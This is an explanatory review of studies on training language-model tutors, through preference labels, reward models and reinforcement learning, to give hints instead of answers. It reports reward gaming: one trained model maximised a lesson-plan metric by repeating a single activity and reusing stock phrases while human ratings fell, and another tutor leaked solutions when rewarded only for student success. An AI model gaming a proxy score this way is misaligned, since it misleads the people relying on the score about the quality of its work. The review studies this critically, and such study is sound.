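*Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) started with about 1,700 biology tutoring conversations that GPT-4 had made up. Before each reply, the tutor had to fill in three fields: how good the student's last answer was, which of twelve actions to take, and whether the current part of the problem was finished. For example, after a wrong answer, action 1 is to point out the mistake and give a hint. Action 2 is to give the solution, but only after several failed attempts.

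The researchers first trained smaller models to imitate 600 of these conversations. To make preference pairs, they had GPT-4 and the smaller tutor reply to the same simulated student. If the two filled in any of the three fields differently, the researchers marked GPT-4's reply as preferred without having a person compare the replies.

Suppose a student looking for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add to −5 suggests −1 and −6. Both tutors mark this as wrong, but GPT-4 gives a hint while the smaller tutor gives the roots. The resulting pair favours the hint. A pair also arises if both tutors give a hint but only one marks the answer as partly correct. The labels reward tutoring the way GPT-4 does it, and only some of them concern giving away answers.

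Sonkar and colleagues compared three ways of learning from the preferences: direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model; IPO, which adds a term against overfitting; and KTO, which needs only replies marked good or bad. On 450 new conversations, tutors trained by imitation alone filled in the fields as GPT-4 did 64% of the time for Llama, 65% for Mistral and 23% for Zephyr. After DPO the figures were 77%, 74% and 73%, and IPO and KTO came within 3 points of these. The match rate for Llama's imitation-only tutor also fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth round of conversation, while the preference-trained versions stayed near 75%.

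GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the answer key, so these scores measure how closely the small models copied it. A second test compares hints with solutions more directly. Wherever GPT-4 had given a hint, the researchers had it write another reply that gave the solution instead, then measured each model's perplexity on both replies. Perplexity measures how unexpected a reply is to a model, and a value of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. The table gives the hint's perplexity first and the solution's second, for replies to a wrong answer.

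| Model | Before training on tutoring | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.02 / 2.04 | 1.77 / 2.44 | 1.70 / 2.45 |
| Mistral | 2.11 / 2.06 | 2.06 / 5.51 | 1.86 / 5.49 |
| Zephyr | 2.05 / 2.09 | 2.09 / 13.90 | 1.91 / 16.44 |

Small differences per token add up over a reply. If both replies were 30 tokens long, the original Llama would be 1.3 times as likely to write the hint as the solution, and after imitation it would be about 15,000 times as likely.

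Most of the change came from the demonstrations. DPO widened the gap a little for Llama and Mistral and more for Zephyr, but KTO narrowed it for Mistral. Sonkar and colleagues conclude that preference training is much better than imitation at promoting guidance. Their first test supports this conclusion better than their second does.

The first column doesn't fit the usual explanation well. Sonkar and colleagues write that these models, which had already had ordinary assistant training, were more inclined to give direct solutions, but the figures show almost no preference for either the solution or the hint. If ordinary training had made the models strongly prefer solutions, the solution should have been clearly less surprising to them than the hint. However, the models were only rating text that GPT-4 had written in the middle of a tutoring conversation, which may not be a good guide to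 what they would write when a user sends a bare equation.

### Google's instructions for teaching

Google applied the same idea in its LearnLM models. Later papers cite the first LearnLM report, published by Jurenka and colleagues in May 2024, for the usual explanation of why assistants give answers. At that stage, Google trained the tutor by imitation on a mix of synthetic and human-written data, after Gemini's standard training had finished.

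By December the team had changed its approach. Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues (2024), in *LearnLM*, report that schools, companies and other organisations had convinced them that nobody could define good tutoring for every age, subject and culture. Developers most wanted a model that obeyed their own instructions, such as "do not give away the answer", even when a student tried to get around them.

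The team began each training conversation with a different instruction that described the teaching in it. Raters then compared replies by how well they followed the instruction, and the team used their judgments to train a reward model. Vague instructions were harmful because models learn to ignore instructions that don't help them predict the reply. Training the model to imitate the conversations helped somewhat, and reinforcement learning with the reward model helped considerably more.

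When raters judge whether a reply follows the instruction it was given, one label no longer has to suit both the engineer and the student. A hint can be rated higher under one instruction and the roots under another. This also let Google mix the teaching data into Gemini's ordinary training without the two kinds of data conflicting. But a student who sends "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" with no instruction about how to reply gets whatever kind of answer the model learned from the ordinary data.

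Modi and colleagues also write that today's AI systems are "tuned to present information by default". They didn't test this, but they work for a company that can see its own training data, so their remark is stronger evidence than the same claim from outsiders would be.

To evaluate the model, teaching experts played learners in 49 scenarios, each talking to LearnLM and a rival, in either order, for at least ten turns. (The paper gives the number of role-players as both 168 and 186.) About three other experts read each pair of conversations and marked on a seven-point scale which tutor was better and by how much. They made 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations.

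| LearnLM compared with | Reviewers' average preference for LearnLM | Preference of the experts who played the learner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +31% | For LearnLM |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11% | None of any size |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +13% | None of any size |

The percentages are average strengths of preference, not shares of comparisons won. Only the last row isolates the effect of the teaching data, because Google built LearnLM from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The effect was modest, and the people who role-played learners didn't notice it. The arena found a similar difference between role-players and reviewers.

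Role-players who preferred LearnLM mentioned giving away answers more often, in 32 of 94 explanations, against 15 of 80 from those who preferred the other tutor. One role-player complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed it. All the models received the same teaching instructions, so the comparison shows how well they followed those instructions, not what they do without them. All the models are also long out of date.

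### Rewarding the student's next answer

A developer can judge a reply by whether the student gets the next step right, rather than by whether it looks like good teaching. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs this way in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, using mathematics conversations in which crowdworkers had tutored a simulated student.

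1. For each point in a conversation, they collected the human tutor's reply and replies from GPT-4o and two small Llama models.
2. A model trained to follow students' knowledge predicted the probability, y, that the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly.
3. GPT-4o scored the reply, r, using a rubric. It covers accuracy, progress, finding the error, hinting, withholding the final answer and encouragement.
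4. The combined score was λy + (1 − λ)r, with λ normally 0.5. Two replies formed a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1.

The weight λ on correct answers matters because students are more likely to answer easy questions correctly. In an invented example, a student has a 50% chance of correctly answering "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?", which has a rubric score of 0.9. The student has a 95% chance with "What is −2 plus −3?", but that question's rubric score is 0.6 because it does most of the thinking for the student. With λ at 0.5, the combined scores are 0.70 and 0.775, too close to form a pair. With λ at 0.75, they are 0.60 and 0.86, and the tutor learns to ask the easier question.

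After training, Llama 3.1 8B asked questions that students would answer correctly 65% of the time, according to the prediction model, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. Its rubric score, 9.37 out of 10, almost matched GPT-4o's 9.40. Scarlatos and colleagues found that it had learned to set smaller, more concrete tasks. When a simulated student forgot what a shopkeeper had paid for half a dozen strawberries at $50 a dozen, it asked the student what $50 divided by 2 was. Most of its tasks took more thought than that, but some were simple arithmetic.

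No real student took part as a learner, which Scarlatos and colleagues describe as their most significant limitation. Two university students ranked the replies from 50 points in the conversations by how likely each was to get a correct answer from the student. On average they favoured the trained model, but they hardly agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06), so their ranking is weak support.

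### Rewarding a whole conversation

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of the explanation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a tutor, changing only how much weight the reward gave to teaching.

The tutor talked to a simulated student, played by Llama 3.1 8B, about 10,000 mathematics problems that the student usually got wrong. For each problem they ran eight conversations of up to 16 turns. After each conversation the student tried the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts was the first part of the reward. Model judges then read the whole conversation, looking for leaked answers and for unhelpful tutoring. If any verdict was a rejection, the reward fell by a penalty, λ:

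reward = share of the student's attempts that are correct − λ (only if a judge rejects the conversation)

This λ is used differently from the one in the previous formula. Suppose the tutor just states that x = 2 or x = 3. The student copies this and is right every time, but the judges reject the conversation, so the reward is 1 − λ. Suppose also that the judges accept a guided conversation, after which the student is right 60% of the time, so the reward is 0.6. The guided conversation earns a higher reward only if λ is above 0.4.

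The table shows the results on 500 new problems. A separate model judged whether the tutor had given away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate, in points | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
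| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With the same starting model, problems and simulated student, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations or one out of twenty, depending on the penalty. The λ = 0 condition is a test of the explanation in its original direction. There, rewarding the tutor for getting the problem solved tripled how often it gave the answer, though the starting model had often held back. However, the reward was based on a simulated student's success, not raters' preferences.

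The values in the other rows don't fall steadily. The tutor with λ at 0.75 gave away fewer solutions than the tutors with λ at 1.0 and 1.25, so small differences between settings probably mean little.

Student success was 15 points lower at the last setting than at the first, but this experiment can't show whether the λ = 0 tutor taught more or less than the λ = 1.5 tutor. The simulated student tries the same problem again with the conversation in front of it, so if the conversation contains the answer, it only has to copy. Practice scores in the Turkish high school were misleading in the same way. A better test would give the student x² − 7x + 12 = 0 without the conversation.

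A tutor can also withhold too much. When the researchers used a stricter reward and removed the part that rewarded student success, the tutor gave away solutions in only 3.4% of conversations. But the student's success rate rose by 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. In the same test, Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash gave away solutions in 0.9% of conversations and raised success by 4.3 points.

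Training a model to teach might also make it worse at mathematics, as happened to SocraticLM. According to the October 2026 synthesis *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a second 2024 paper, by Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk, found that training on dialogues between students and tutors damaged models' factual accuracy and reasoning. But Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that their tutors' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and mathematics held steady. This may be because they used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from conversations it wrote itself instead of imitating other people's. They also trained one Qwen tutor by imitation and another with a multi-turn version of DPO. These gave away the solution in about 36% of conversations, more than the untrained model, so teaching data doesn't always produce a tutor that withholds the answer.

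### A higher score and worse teaching

A label that rewards teaching is still only a proxy for teaching. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, October 2026) showed how badly relying on this proxy can turn out, though its experiment was about lesson plans rather than giving answers.

Researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to plan five activities for each of 2,000 invented learners. For each activity, the model made five choices, such as how much support to give and whether the learner should work alone or with others. The researchers scored every choice from −1 to +1 by how well it suited the learner, using tables based on theories of learning, and averaged each learner's 25 scores.

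The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on plans that maximised the score. The training set included the 30 learners for whom Gemini's plans had scored lowest. Thirty-one people with education degrees rated the plans for these learners before and after the change, without knowing what had changed. They also rated plans for eight other learners whose plans the researchers had not changed.

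| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the metric, 30 corrected plans (−1 to +1) | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Educators' average rating, 30 corrected plans (1 to 5) | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' average rating, 8 unchanged plans (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.51 |

Any score that rates activities separately, against a learner who never changes, is highest when the tutor repeats the best-scoring activity. Suppose that for a beginner in algebra, guided factoring practice scores 0.6, a worked example 0.5 and a word problem 0.4. Repeating the factoring practice five times averages 0.6, and any plan that mixes the three averages less. The trained model repeated a single activity in every plan, including the plans for 200 learners it had never seen. For one of the five choices, it gave all 200 the same option, iterative practice. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, while the overall average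 rose from 0.30 to 0.42.

Educators noticed the repetition. Two people coded their comments and found complaints about it in 19% to 25% of those on the weakest aspect of the corrected plans. The plans that drew these complaints averaged 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the others. But the repetition doesn't account for the whole fall. The corrected plans also had stock descriptions that no longer mentioned the learner, because the model had memorised phrases from its training data and reproduced them word for word in 748 of 750 cases. No educator rated Qwen3-32B's plans from before the training. The researchers compared the two models by computing the same measures for both, and found them nearly identical.

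Even before the training, educators had rated the plans that scored lowest on the metric about the same as those that scored highest. However, they gave 90% of all plans a 4 or 5, which left little room for differences. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz also tried assuming that the learner progresses from one activity to the next. Repetition was then no longer the best plan, but the new score still didn't follow the educators' ratings.

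Contrary to what they write, the reward used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues doesn't seem to have the same flaw, because its judges read the whole conversation and give one verdict on it. The warning applies better to Scarlatos and colleagues, who score each reply separately. If a student had already found −2 and −3, a tutor trained that way could keep asking easy questions about sums and score well each time.

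### How seldom anyone tests the students

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* covers 88 studies of AI tutoring published through August 2026. Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some way, 10 measured what people learned, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

By the synthesis's own coding, one of the 15 studies that trained a tutor measured human learning. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose which practice problem a high-school student should get next. Over five months, students whose problems adapted to them did better on a final exam taken without help than students who got a fixed sequence. The training changed the order of the problems, not how much of a solution the tutor revealed. So there is some evidence that teaching labels affect what tutors write, but none of the 15 studies shows that a tutor trained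 to hold back answers teaches people more than the same tutor without that training.

The simulated students in these experiments are a weak substitute for real ones. According to the synthesis, comparisons with real tutoring sessions still find that simulated students make different mistakes, talk differently and learn differently. A tutor can also learn what a particular simulator responds to and raise its score without anyone noticing that real students would respond differently.

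### Other causes of answer-giving

An assistant might answer in full because of its training labels, but also because of the text it learned from in pretraining, because its users ask for answers, or because nobody has told it to teach.

The evidence for the last of these is strong. When Scarlatos and colleagues gave the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B a prompt with their teaching criteria, GPT-4o judged that 94% of its replies withheld the final answer. The full training could raise that figure only slightly, to 99%, and mainly changed the kind of question the tutor asked.

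The 94% figure is per reply, so the chance of a leak grows over a conversation. If each reply had an independent 6% chance of giving the answer away, five replies would do so 27% of the time. That is close to the 29% for the untrained Qwen tutor, although the models and problems differ and real leaks probably aren't independent. In a later test by Macina and colleagues, the same untrained Qwen model gave away the solution in 93% of conversations, so the instructions, the problems or the judge's standard can evidently change the leak rate about as much as training can.

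A prompt can get a model to give hints, as in Study Mode, but it doesn't explain the model's default behavior. Developers set that default in training, and Google deliberately left it unchanged in its method.

StudyChat showed that users' requests matter too, but they can't explain the results in the reinforcement learning experiment. Every tutor had the same simulated students, who either offered an attempt or waited for the tutor to start, but the share of conversations with a leaked solution ranged from 5% to 90% across tutors.

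Pretraining data contains many questions followed by answers, but pretraining is the hardest cause to assess because none of these experiments tested a model straight after it. The closest comparison is still from Shaikh and colleagues, whose Mistral model asked fewer follow-up questions after preference training, but they started with a conversation dataset rather than exercises.

The missing experiment would compare one open model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after preference training. Researchers would give each version the same few hundred exercises from students and count the hints. If most of the answer-giving appeared only after preference training, raters' labels would be the likely cause. If the pretrained version already answered nearly everything, the labels would matter much less. A pretrained model only continues text, so the researchers would have to write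 each exercise as part of a conversation, and the result could depend on whether they called the second speaker "Assistant" or "Tutor".
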